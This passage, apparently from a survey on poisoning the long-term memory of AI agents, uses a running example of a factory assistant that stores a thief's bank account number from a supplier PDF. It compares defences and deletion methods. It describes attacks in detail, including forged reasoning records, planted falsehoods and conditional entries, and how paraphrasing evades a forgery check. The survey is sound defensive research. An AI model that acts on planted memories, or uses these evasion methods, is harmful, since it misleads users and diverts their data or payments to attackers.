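| None | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Store only user messages | 5% | 89% | 70% |
| No writes after outside content | 5% | 71% | 0% |
| 80-character cap | 30% | 89% | 88% |
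| Labels | 0% | 71% | 0% |

The 5% rates may not all reflect failures to protect memory. The attack also succeeded in 5% of cases against an assistant with no long-term memory, perhaps because the hostile email was still in the inbox.

The length cap is a weak defence because the search can find shorter wording, and a new account number would fit easily within 80 characters. With the explicit list, attack success on Gemini stayed at 85%, while average usefulness fell from 74% to 59%.

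The harmonic mean shows whether a defence has broken one kind of task completely. For success rates x₁ to x₇, it is

H = 7 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + ... + 1/x₇)

When the harness stores only user messages, the assistant succeeds every time at six kinds of task, but it recalls its own earlier suggestions 25% of the time. The ordinary average of the seven success rates is 89%, while the harmonic mean is 7 / (6 + 1/0.25) = 70%. If the lowest rate fell to 1%, the harmonic mean would be 7 / (6 + 100), or under 7%. As that rate approaches zero, so does the harmonic mean, however well the assistant does on the other tasks.

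An assistant with a harmonic mean of zero can therefore still be useful. With labels, the success rate for email replies fell to zero, whether the reply used words the user supplied or facts stored in a session that had read the inbox, but recall was unaffected. With writes blocked instead, the assistant could send a reply the user had dictated, but it remembered nothing from a session in which it had opened the inbox.

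The 71% average success rate with labels may be too high. Das and colleagues expected labels to also block a third kind of reply, which combines an incoming email with facts from earlier clean sessions. But all of these replies succeeded in the tests, possibly because some tasks didn't require the assistant to open the inbox. If they had all failed, the average would have been about 56%.

A company can weight the tasks by how often its staff need them. Das and colleagues give three sets of weights, which they describe as plausible scenarios rather than data about real users. Applying two of them to the same Gemini results gives these averages:

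| Defence | Mostly recalling information | Mostly handling email |
|---|---|---|
| Store only user messages | 87% | 90% |
| No writes after outside content | 91% | 72% |
| Labels | 90% | 72% |

For an assistant that mainly answers questions from memory, labels stop the attack completely and keep the assistant about as useful as the other two rules do. They suit an email assistant much less well, because most of its work is reading messages and replying to them.

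### False answers and pasted text

The guarantee covers only sending data. Suppose the colleague asks which account the pump supplier uses, and the assistant recalls the false rule and displays the thief's number. The session is tainted, but the harness blocks no tools because the assistant doesn't need to send anything. The colleague types the number into the bank's website, and the factory loses the money.

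Blocking the write works better here, since the false number never becomes a memory. But the PDF may still be in the document index, where a search can find it again. Labels could also help if the harness used them to mark the answer, for example with a note that the number is unconfirmed and comes from an outside file. The colleague could still ignore that warning.

These defences also fail if the clerk copies the invoicing terms out of the PDF and pastes them into the chat. The harness treats the pasted text as an ordinary user message, so it leaves the session marked clean, and the rule that stores only user messages stores the thief's text along with the clerk's question. If the thief altered the PDF's character table, the pasted account number may differ from the one on the page. FIDES has the same weakness because it normally treats the user's messages as trusted. The prefilled links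 that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons exploit this weakness too.

A harness could treat long pasted passages as outside content. It would also classify a user's own notes that way if they were pasted from another program, and it would miss an account number that somebody retyped instead of pasting.

### Labels for parts of a memory

Under the four rules, one email taints a whole session. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) explains that finer tracking is difficult because models paraphrase and combine their inputs, which can separate a claim from its label. It adds that distrusting everything derived from outside text would block much useful work. *AgentKernel* (2026) argues that labelling individual memory entries can keep memory usable. Two other designs from 2026 are intended to track a source's influence more closely.

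Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, describe how an agent's summaries can attribute untrusted instructions to the user. For example, a web page contains an instruction to resume a certain workflow, and the summary records this as something the user usually does. Because the summary omits the source, the instruction gains the user's authority. In tests based on AgentDojo, at least 95.8% of each model's summaries made this kind of change.

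Their defence keeps the source in a separate record that the summarising model cannot edit. It ranks sources from unknown, through outside content, trusted tools and the user's history, up to explicit user confirmation and the system itself. Each claim in a memory gets no more authority than the least trusted source supporting it:

authority(claim) ≤ min(authority(source₁), authority(source₂), ...)

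The harness then compares this authority with the risk of the proposed action. Outside content can authorize reading, but sending, paying or changing a password requires the user's confirmation. The factory's assistant could still recall the supplier's delivery times from the PDF, but a payment to the account on page nine would need the user's confirmation first.

Without a defence, memories written by Qwen2.5-14B led to an unauthorised action in 93.3% of the synthetic attacks. The new check stopped all of these attacks, and actions that a user had already confirmed still worked. But the harmless cases already had those confirmations on record, so the test does not measure how often users would have to stop and give one. The check also depends on the harness recording every source and confirmation correctly.

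MemLineage estimates how strongly each recalled memory influenced a new one. If the estimate is above a threshold, the new memory inherits any taint from the recalled one. The assistant may still use a tainted memory in conversation, but the harness refuses a sensitive action that depends on it.

Repeated rewriting can wear this link away. In one of the simulations by Ouyang and Hou, the estimated influence starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% at each further step. After five steps, the last link has a weight of

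0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22

A threshold of 0.3 would miss the link, and the planted content would be labelled clean. A lower threshold catches the link but taints more harmless memories, which was the drawback of the coarse rule. One of the three estimation methods relies on a second language model, so a model's judgement again helps decide what untrusted text may influence.

MemLineage stopped all three kinds of attack in a test with scripted attacks that did not adapt to it. In a test with a real model, the standard attack succeeded on only one of six banking tasks even without a defence. When Ouyang and Hou deliberately made the set-up vulnerable, all six attacks succeeded without MemLineage and none succeeded with it. This confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but gives little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who tries to weaken the links.

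### Asking the user

A harness can also recover usefulness by asking a person to approve actions that its policy would otherwise block. Kolluri and colleagues measured how many approvals this takes on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average for the tasks it completed. Label checks, which let the agent ask only about actions that broke the policy, reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8.

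The Prudentia agent is given the policies and plans around them. It can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. For example, if an email contains ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once rather than approve ten tool calls. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of tasks without prompting the user, compared with 24.3% for the agent that prompted the user every time.

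No people took part in these tests. The counts come from harmless runs and assume that a user would approve every legitimate action and stop every attack. Real users are less careful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 incident reports about agents. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompts did not make clear what the user was approving.

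Showing fewer prompts can therefore improve security if the remaining ones get more attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and automatically approving actions inside it cut prompts by 84%. This works only if the sandbox is set up correctly. It would also do little for the factory, because its payments have to leave the computer.

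Endorsement requires the fewest questions but is especially risky for long documents. The clerk might well endorse the supplier's PDF because it came from a known supplier and the delivery times looked right. That would mark all twelve pages clean, including page nine, which the clerk never read. Approving each memory or payment individually takes more staff time, but it ensures that somebody sees the account number.

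The question also has to come from the harness. In Rehberger's attack on Gemini, the user typed "yes" to a harmless offer and the model treated this as permission to save false memories. Xu and colleagues accept a confirmation only if the interface recorded it for the same user, action and target, so a "yes" about holiday closures would not authorise a new bank account. They do not address attackers who trick a user into giving a real confirmation. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the data's labels and origin in the confirmation prompt, but leave the prompt's design to future work. At the factory, such a prompt could show the new account number beside the one on last year's invoice and list page nine of an uploaded PDF as the source of the change. The colleague would then have a reason to phone the supplier before approving the payment.

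## Separating memories by trust and checking them before use

If the harness blocks the memory write, the assistant loses the supplier's delivery times along with the false payment rule. If it labels the memory as tainted, the assistant keeps both but can't send email in any session that recalls them. Some designs try to reduce these losses by storing outsiders' claims but limiting what they can influence. Others check each entry when the agent writes it or when a later request retrieves it.

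### Zones with different authority

OpenClaw loads its memory files without marking how much authority each line should have. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this with a harmless note telling the agent to include a short review of risks in its reports. The agent added the review in 14 of 30 office tasks that didn't ask for one. A user instruction against the review reduced this to zero, and a rule in memory against unrequested additions reduced it to four. The agent therefore often treated a remembered line as a standing instruction. A user could override the line, but only by anticipating the unwanted behaviour.

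ZoneClaw, published in October 2026, divides OpenClaw's memory into zones. A memory zone is a part of long-term memory whose entries all have the same authority, meaning the same limits on what they may influence:

| Zone | Contents | What the entries may influence |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The user's own rules, which no agent can edit | Plans, actions and decisions about other entries |
| Trusted | Facts that the user confirmed or that agree with approved sources | Plans and actions |
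| Untrusted | Claims from emails, web pages and other outside material, with their source | No actions, unless the Gatekeeper promotes the entry |

Four separate model processes work with these zones. The Observer reads outside material and records claims in the untrusted zone, but cannot send or post anything. The Gatekeeper compares each claim with the policy and trusted zones, and it alone can move a claim into the trusted zone. The Observer has no access to the policy or trusted zones, so it can't use their contents to reword a claim to pass the Gatekeeper's check. The Planner breaks the user's request into steps and the Executor carries them out, and neither reads the untrusted zone.

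At the factory, the Observer would record the thief's account number as a claim from the supplier's PDF. The Gatekeeper would find a different number in the trusted zone and would not move the claim there. In April, the Executor would pay the old account. If the supplier really had changed banks, the Executor would still pay the old account until somebody confirmed the new number.

### What the zones stopped and what they cost

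Ma and colleagues tested four planted claims on four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus. In each trial the agent met the claim during an ordinary task, and a new session then began with only the memory files carried over. These are the totals for the four models, with 120 trials per claim:

| Planted claim | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, ZoneClaw | User's task completed, ZoneClaw |
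|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing email needs a blind copy to an archive address | 109 | 0 | 117 |
| Status updates also belong in a second chat channel | 94 | 0 | 114 |
| The official documentation has moved to a new site | 111 | 6 | 113 |
| A certain shop is now the place to buy a product | 58 | 0 | 114 |

The attack success rate fell from 78% to about 1%, and all six remaining successes were on Qwen3.7-Plus. With Sonnet 4.6, the untrusted zone still held the attacker's claim in 119 of 120 trials, but the Gatekeeper never promoted it. When the researchers kept the zones but copied every observation into the trusted one, the attacks succeeded in 34 of 60 trials.

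The Gatekeeper also has to promote useful facts, or the agent would learn nothing from its email. In a separate test, it promoted three harmless facts, including a project codename and a travel code, in all 30 trials, and never promoted a rule about copying email to an outsider. Trusted memory probably did not contain the codename or the travel code beforehand, so the Gatekeeper seems to have judged a claim's likely consequences as well as whether a trusted entry supported it. It might therefore have promoted a false codename too.

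On 30 office tasks with no attack, ZoneClaw reduced the average share of requirements that the agent met from 50.6% to 47.0%, and the number of tasks in which it met at least 80% of them from ten to eight. With so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance. ZoneClaw also made the email task cost 1.74 times as much. The task took 2.26 times as long, mainly because the four processes wait for one another. Dividing the work also caused some failures. In one trial, the user had authorised a post, but the Planner didn't pass the authorisation on and the Executor refused.

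Ma and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the design. In one attack, the email also claimed that the copying rule had passed a change review and was already in use. Another attack split the rule between two emails. Neither succeeded in 15 trials. The forged approval was in the untrusted zone, so it couldn't support another claim. However, with only 15 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 20%, and both attacks used the same email scenario and model.

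### Scoring single entries

Zoning requires restructuring the agent, whereas a check on individual entries can be added to most existing memory systems. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) propose such a check in *When Agents Remember Too Much* to defend against an attack they call GhostWriter. The attacker sends an email or calendar invitation containing a plausible falsehood, such as a claim that a colleague's address has changed. The agent stores it and later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker.

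They tried 16 scenarios on five memory systems, including Mem0, with four models. The agents stored about 98% of the falsehoods, far more than OpenClaw did in MPBench, because most of these systems keep nearly everything they process. The stored entries changed the agents' behaviour about 60% of the time. PromptArmor, the filter that uses a model to find injections, detected 85% of the attacks phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as false statements or polite requests.

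Their defence, AM-Sentry, offers three policies for deciding what to store. The simplest asks a judge model whether the entry will be useful. The middle policy has the judge give four scores between 0 and 1, which ordinary software combines:

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

risk = type × (1 − origin)

The harness stores the entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for an instruction and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 0.2 for an untrusted sender, 0.5 for a client and 1 for the user. An instruction from an untrusted sender has a risk of 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, so the harness rejects it. The same instruction from a client has a risk of 0.5, so the harness stores it if its usefulness is above 0.4.

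A false account number scores even better. If the judge classes it as a fact, its risk is zero whoever sent it. If the judge also rates it essential but completely untrustworthy, its usefulness is 0.6, so the harness still stores it. In the tests, this policy admitted at least 70% of the planted entries with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Under the strictest policy, a judge answers seven questions about each entry, including whether it could cause harm, and rejects the entry outright if that answer is worrying enough. A second judge then looks for signs that an injection has misled the first. With three of the models, this policy reduced the share of planted entries that were stored to an average of 15%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, handled the checklist badly and stored 77%.

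AM-Sentry can also screen entries when the agent recalls them, dropping any that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, or contain orders or unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. With both checks, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on average against the three stronger models, and 20% against Llama. In a simulated working week, the agents' answers matched the reference answers almost as well as before. Torres and colleagues tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence.

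### Trust scores that block everything or miss the attack

A trust score helps only if poisoned entries score differently from honest ones. In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tested this in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, using an agent that answers questions about health records. The attack was based on MINJA, a 2025 method that needs only ordinary messages from a user who shares the agent's memory with others. The attacker asks a normal question and attaches a false note, such as a claim that one patient's records are now under another patient's number. The agent follows the note and stores the exchange. The attacker repeats the question with shorter and shorter notes until the stored record looks routine. A doctor who later asks about the first patient may get the second patient's data.

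The defence gave each candidate entry a trust score between 0 and 1. A guard model assessed whether the agent's code was safe and relevant, and further checks compared the answer with the known correct one and searched for typical poisoning phrases. A stored entry's score then declined with age. A working hospital system would usually lack the known correct answers, so the defence had an easier task in the test.

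With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, because none scored above 0.4. This kept poisoned entries out but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence accepted 82 of 151 candidates, each with a perfect score of 1.0, but 54 of those 82 were poisoned.

Adjusting the threshold would not have fixed the second case, because the 54 poisoned entries and the 28 harmless ones had the same score. Any threshold would keep them all or reject them all. The decline with age would not separate them either, since it treats entries of the same age alike. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking a claimed change of patient number against a database that the agent can't alter, which would give the check information that the attacker doesn't control.

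### Entries that are harmless alone or for the moment

Even a well-calibrated score can fail if the harm is not in any one entry. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, July 2026) measured this with a benchmark of 1,227 cases, which is separate from the attack of the same name described earlier. Some cases plant a single harmful entry. Others spread the harm over several entries, or plant one that has no effect until a certain situation arises.

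Suppose the factory's assistant stores these two notes from different documents:

- The supplier's pump invoices go to its equipment account.
- The supplier's equipment account has the following number (the thief's).

Neither note redirects a payment on its own, because the first contains no number and the second omits what the account is for. An agent that combines them sends the pump money to the thief.

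Gao and colleagues detect such combinations by removing entries and observing how the answer changes. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes from removing each note alone, and Δ₁₂ the change from removing both. The interaction between them is

Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

A change from the thief's account to the correct one counts as 1. Removing either note stops the attack, and so does removing both, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If one note caused all the harm and the other had no effect, Ω would be 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

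A poisoned entry can have no effect until a certain date. For example, a note might say that invoices dated in December go to the supplier's year-end account, and then give the thief's account number. Removing the note doesn't change the answer to a question about a November invoice, so its influence is 0 and a test of the memory in November would find nothing wrong. When someone asks about a December invoice, removing the note changes the answer completely, so its influence is 1.

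These are the shares of cases in which the agent gave the attacker's answer, averaged over ten models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash:

| Defence | Single harmful entry | Harm spread over entries | Entry that waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Consistency check at writing | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Judge model at writing | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Trust-score sanitisation from Sunil and colleagues | 8% | 30% | 37% |
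| Less weight for unreliable sources at recall | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Consistency check, source weights and anomaly filter | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The consistency check stopped about nine-tenths of the attacks that used a single entry, but just over half of those that spread the harm across several entries. Giving less weight to unreliable sources was the most effective single defence against the spread-out attacks, probably because they fail if one fragment is missing. When the agent retrieved all the fragments, they determined its answer in 84% of cases.

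Gao and colleagues describe these failures as a structural blind spot of checks made when a memory is written. This is convincing for fragments but less so for entries that wait for a condition. One of their examples tells the agent to send a blind copy of the monthly financial report to an outside address. Both the condition and the order are visible when the agent stores the entry, and the judge model did slightly better on waiting entries than on fragments. The strongest combination of defences left the agents' accuracy on clean tasks almost unchanged, at 93.8% compared with 94.4%. But all the attacks were fixed in advance, so none adapted to the defences.

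### Agreement among related memories

A check at recall can examine several entries together and in the context of the current request. A-MemGuard does this by comparing the reasoning that each memory leads to, much as RobustRAG compares the answers from separate passages. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, describe the steps:

1. The agent retrieves several memories related to the request.
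2. For each memory, the model separately explains what it would do, and the program reduces the explanation to a chain of linked steps.
3. A scoring function measures how far each chain departs from the others.
4. The harness drops any memory whose chain departs by more than a set threshold, and stores that chain as a lesson.
5. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with the stored lessons and revises the plan if it resembles one.

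Suppose an invoice arrives with new bank details and the assistant retrieves five records of similar cases. Four lead to "new details, phone the supplier, then pay" and one leads to "new details, then pay". The fifth stands out, although it might have looked ordinary on its own. The lesson from this case should also stop the assistant from recording a mistaken payment and later copying it.

Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success by more than 95% on several benchmarks, but by just over 60% for indirect attacks in which the agent's own mistakes become new memories. They assume that most records in memory are legitimate. Sunil and colleagues found that legitimate records give some protection even without a check. Their attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 62% of the time with an empty memory and 7% when the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted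 patient. The rate rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three and the attacker sent more messages.

The method also needs something to compare. Torres and colleagues argue that it doesn't suit factual memories, because these contain no chains of reasoning. *MemForm* (2026), another benchmark of memory poisoning, includes an adapted version that skips the check when there is only one record. The factory may well have only one entry for the pump supplier's account, in which case this version would not check it.

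### Forged reasoning

An attacker who can plant enough entries can make them the majority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called FARMA, designed to do this by forging the agent's records of its own past decisions. In the factory, a forged record might state that somebody had already confirmed the supplier's new bank details by phone, so no further check was needed. Such a record gives no order and contains no suspicious word such as "skip".

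FARMA first plants three such records, then adds ten more that each cite the earlier ones as precedent. An agent that retrieves only a few records may then see only forgeries that agree with each other, and an honest record would stand out among them.

FARMA succeeded against a health-records agent in all 50 trials with each of three models, with or without A-MemGuard. It succeeded less often against agents that could see other evidence when deciding. A-MemGuard reduced FARMA's success rate from 52% to 46% against a question-answering agent and from 48% to 38% against a shopping agent.

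FARMA assumes the attacker can write to the memory store and mark entries as the agent's own work. The thief can't do that, but a file can contain a false record of a past task, and HERMES stored most such records in MPBench. If the harness records only who wrote an entry, it will correctly list the agent but omit the PDF that the entry came from.

SENTINEL, the defence that Karamchandani and colleagues propose, inspects each record before storing it. It has five layers, but only the last made a difference against FARMA. This layer gives a score from 0 to 1 for each of five signs of forgery:

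- an outside source for something written like an internal record
- a claim to more precedents than the memory contains
- many stock phrases such as "established pattern"
- a claim of perfect results over many runs
- an opening typical of forged records

The harness averages the five scores and rejects the record if the average is above 0.5. SENTINEL reduced FARMA's success rate to zero on the health-records and shopping agents and to 6% on the question-answering agent. It rejected none of 326 harmless records.

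However, the researchers took the list of stock phrases from FARMA's own templates. In a preliminary test, SENTINEL gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew the patterns and paraphrased the records. The scoring makes evasion easy because FARMA's records name the agent as their source, so the first score is zero. An attacker who also avoids any two of the other four signs can score at most 2/5 = 0.4, and the harness stores the record.

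A check on how entries arrived might be harder to evade by rewording them than a check on their content. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das argue that coordinated attacks leave traces in the metadata of the retrieved entries, which content checks ignore. A single planted entry would leave no such pattern.

### What each check relies on

| Design | What it relies on | Result against an attacker who knows the defence |
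|---|---|---|
| ZoneClaw | Correct trusted entries and a Gatekeeper that outsiders can't persuade | No success in 30 trials |
| AM-Sentry | A capable judge model and correct information about the source | No test |
| Trust scores | A guard model that scores poisoned entries lower than honest ones | No test |
| A-MemGuard | Several related memories, most of them honest | FARMA succeeded in 38% to 100% of trials |
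| SENTINEL | Forgeries that keep their usual wording | Paraphrasing defeated it |

Information about a memory's source is useful only if the harness records it correctly and the source is honest. AM-Sentry's middle policy gives an internal email an origin score of 0.8, so an email sent by an attacker from a colleague's hijacked mailbox gets the same score. A summary can also omit the source of a claim, and Ouyang and Hou point out that a filter that reads only the text then can't tell a poisoned summary from a harmless one.

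Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. In the health-records study, the same model ran both the agent and its guard, so wording that worked on one was likely to work on the other.

Ma and colleagues tested ZoneClaw's Gatekeeper without the policy and trusted zones, giving it only the claim and its source. It promoted the attacker's claim in 46 of 60 trials, compared with none when it had those zones. The Executor still refused to act on most of the promoted claims, and the attacks succeeded in only five trials. A new supplier would put the Gatekeeper in a similar position, because the trusted zone would hold no account number to compare with the one in the PDF. The factory's rule about phoning suppliers would help if the user had written it into the policy zone, since it applies to new bank details from any supplier.

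## Finding, undoing and deleting poisoned memories

If the false account number gets past every check, the factory will probably find out when the real supplier asks why nobody has paid. The clerk then opens the assistant's memory settings and deletes the entry with the thief's number. By then, the assistant may have copied the number into other entries or learned to skip the second approval.

### How one entry becomes several

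Suppose the assistant's memory contains these entries:

| Entry | Date | What the model saw when it wrote the entry | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account note | 3 March | The supplier's PDF | The supplier's new account number |
| Delivery note | 3 March | The supplier's PDF | Pumps take three weeks to arrive |
| Holiday rota | 4 March | The clerk's message | Who is away in April |
| Supplier profile | 31 March | The account note and the delivery note | Delivery time and account number |
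| Payment skill | 2 April | The supplier profile and an invoice | Pay the account in the profile, with no second approval |

Deleting the account note leaves the profile and the skill in place. A search for the account number would find the profile but miss the skill, which contains no number. The third column is a derivation record, which lists each entry's sources. An operator can follow this record from the PDF to find both notes, the profile and the skill, without deleting the holiday rota.

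Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, call this set the lineage closure. For a set Φ of items to forget, it is

Cl(Φ) = Φ ∪ {o : Anc(o) ∩ Φ ≠ ∅}

Here Anc(o) contains everything the entry o derives from, directly or through other entries. The closure contains everything the PDF could have influenced, including entries it did not corrupt, such as the delivery note, which is true.

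The factory also has to delete the PDF itself. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a test where researchers deleted an itinerary from a personal agent's memory and confirmed that it was gone. After eleven idle minutes, an entry reappeared, because the agent still had the source material and the conversation history. If the supplier's PDF stays in the factory's index or file library, the assistant could store the false rule again.

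Skills are especially hard to clean up. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave poisoned records of past tasks to software that turns such records into skills. In 10 of 25 test tasks, the agent then selected a skill that broke a safety policy. After the researchers deleted the original records, it still did so in 8. A language model judge flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records but only 11.4% of the skills made from them, so inspecting the skills would not have helped much. The study used one model and measured which skills the agent selected, not whether it carried out the harmful action.

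Later skills can also build on earlier ones. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which removing the harmful skills recovered little of the agent's lost performance. Removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

### Measuring what a deletion leaves behind

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted random secret codes in chat histories. The agent stored each history as raw messages, key facts or one-sentence summaries. The researchers then deleted each code and tried to recover it by asking for it, by asking what the agent remembered about the user, and by requesting a developer's memory dump.

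Their Forgetting Residue Score is the share of codes that the agent still revealed word for word. They calculate it separately for the original messages and the summaries, and report the higher of the two:

| Deletion method | Gemma 3 12B, raw messages | Gemma 3 12B, key facts | Gemma 3 12B, one sentence | GPT-4o-mini, key facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 21% | 19% | 20% |
| Erase the code from the original messages only | 0% | 21% | 19% | 22% |
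| Also rewrite the summaries from the cleaned messages | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Erase the code from messages and summaries | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the code with a redaction mark everywhere | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even when nobody deleted anything, the agent revealed no more than the 20% that remained after deletion, because the summarising model had already dropped most of the codes. Where a code had reached a summary, cleaning the original messages made no measurable difference. A supplier's account number would probably reach the summary more often than a random code, since it looks worth keeping.

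The three methods that left nothing behind all changed the summaries as well as the messages. The deletion test used only fifty conversations and looked for exact text, and it did not check what embeddings or caches might still reveal. Erasing or redacting a code is also easier than removing a rule that the assistant has reworded. With either method, a search for the account number would not find the payment skill.

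*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had seen a secret and deleted it with matched agents that had never seen it. A single question recovered the secret from Qwen2.5-7B in about two thirds of cases, and never from the matched agents. This rate is higher than in the previous study, partly because the summaries in this study copied the messages word for word. Models could also rebuild a secret from parts stored in separate records, succeeding 62% to 99% of the time when they had the rule for combining the parts.

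Deleting or rebuilding every summary that listed the deleted message as a source left nothing to recover in these tests. The benchmark's records of what each summary was derived from were complete by design, but a real system's records may not be. A filter that blocked the secret from being written again did not remove copies already in memory.

These studies concern secrets, so they count any surviving copy as a failure, but a poisoned memory does harm only if the agent can read it. For example, Ameur and colleagues found that Mem0's delete operation writes the old text into a history table. That matters to someone who wants a door code forgotten, but a poisoned memory stored there can't redirect a payment unless something puts it back into the agent's input.

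Deletion can work well when the operator knows what to delete. When Gao and colleagues removed the known poison from their benchmark's memory store and reran the search, the agents returned to clean answers in over 90% of the cases where the poison had changed the answer. At the factory, somebody would first have to find the poisoned entries.

### Removing the rule without losing the rest

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether agents could find and repair poisoned memories themselves. One of its examples closely resembles the factory's. A PDF for new suppliers contains a payment instruction that is valid only until 30 June. The agent stores the instruction without the date, and in July it pays an obsolete account.

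The researchers ran the benchmark's 310 cases on OpenClaw and HERMES with four memory systems and three models. After a successful poisoning, they gave the agent a neutral request to repair its memory. The request was the same in every case and did not identify the false entry. They then examined the memory itself and ignored what the agent said it had done.

On average, the agents removed or neutralised the false memory in 86.3% of cases, kept all the honest memories that the case required in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. In about 30% of cases, they dealt with the false memory but damaged at least one useful memory. At the factory, that could be the rule about checking new bank details by phone, and losing it would make the next fraud easier.

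The software around the model made a large difference. These are the shares of successful repairs, with honest memories intact, when GPT-5.5 ran the agent:

| Memory system | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in files | 87.5% | 51.2% |
| Mem0 | 86.0% | 62.0% |
| Mem0 with a graph of linked facts | 86.7% | 35.0% |
| A-Mem | 93.3% | 24.0% |

A-Mem had the best result on one agent and the worst on the other, so a company can't choose a memory system by its repair results without testing the system and agent together. The researchers ran each case once per combination of agent and memory system, and the judging model's judgments matched those of human annotators about 91% of the time.

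### The price of a complete derivation record

A derivation record can be used to find every memory entry affected by a poisoned source only if it lists, for each entry, every source that could have influenced it. Ameur and colleagues meet this condition by recording everything in the model's input when it wrote the entry. The harness can do this without knowing how the model works, but the record then links many entries to sources the model didn't use to write them.

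Suppose each entry draws on f source messages and a random share p of all messages has to go. The share of entries that survive is approximately

(1 − p)^f

With p = 1% and f = 100, only 37% survive. With f = 4, 96% do.

When Qwen2.5-7B summarised whole sessions and also saw earlier summaries, forgetting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories, compared with 3.8% when it extracted facts from four messages at a time. A poisoned file is usually a single source, but forgetting even one source can erase many memories. When a smaller model summarised whole sessions, forgetting one message erased an average of 58 derived memories, out of roughly 190 per conversation. As with taint labels, the worst case is a harness that loads its whole memory list into every session.

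Rebuilding the affected summaries recovers most of the performance lost by forgetting messages. Forgetting 1% of messages halved the session summariser's score on questions about the conversations, from 27.8 to 13.8. When the model summarised the affected sessions again without those messages, the score rose to 27.9. The version that read four messages at a time dropped only from 31.8 to 30.7 before any rebuilding.

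Listing fewer sources for each entry would save more memories from deletion but miss some links. When Ameur and colleagues listed only the three sources most similar to each entry, entries that were derived from a forgotten secret and mentioned its subject survived for 13 of 71 secrets. In a poisoning case, the supplier profile could survive in the same way.

Their system, LinEra, also encrypts each entry with a key calculated from its sources' keys. Destroying the PDF's key makes all its recorded descendants unreadable, including copies in backups, so nobody has to track them down. An attacker who later obtained all the files and current keys recovered 70 of the 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each entry had an independent key, and none with LinEra. The method can't remove a claim that also arrived from another source, such as a second email from the thief.

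### Logs, snapshots, expiry and rebuilding

Many memory systems don't keep a complete record of what each memory was derived from, so an operator needs other ways to recover. One aid is an append-only log, where the harness records every write without changing earlier entries. The log shows when a false rule arrived and, if the harness also logs retrievals, which sessions used it, but it doesn't remove anything by itself.

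*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) combines such a log with a snapshot of the whole memory at every write. To roll back, the harness activates an earlier snapshot, and all later reads use only that version. Users can describe the version they want in ordinary words. Su and colleagues report that after a rollback, agents' answers were more consistent with the restored state than those of agents that were only prompted to ignore later information.

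At the factory, restoring the 2 March snapshot would remove the false rule, but also the holiday rota and everything else the assistant had learned since. The operator must know when the poisoning began, because a snapshot from 4 March would still contain the rule. Rolling back memory would not remove a skill stored outside the snapshot or reverse a payment. Lin and colleagues add that later deletions must still apply to a restored snapshot, or it will bring back entries the user has removed.

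Versioning single entries or files loses less. Su and colleagues describe a feature of Google's Vertex AI that keeps past revisions of each memory and lets a developer restore one. Programmers can do much the same for plain text files such as MEMORY.md with a version-control system. But restoring one entry doesn't change anything derived from it, so the factory would also have to correct the profile and the skill.

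Expiry dates limit how long an undiscovered poisoned entry can do harm. In *memorywire*, Munirathinam (2026) proposes a common format for memory operations that includes expiry by age, type, low confidence or lack of use. Expiry by age also deletes old facts that are still true. Expiry by lack of use could keep the thief's payment rule, which the assistant would recall with every invoice, and delete a safety rule that is rarely needed.

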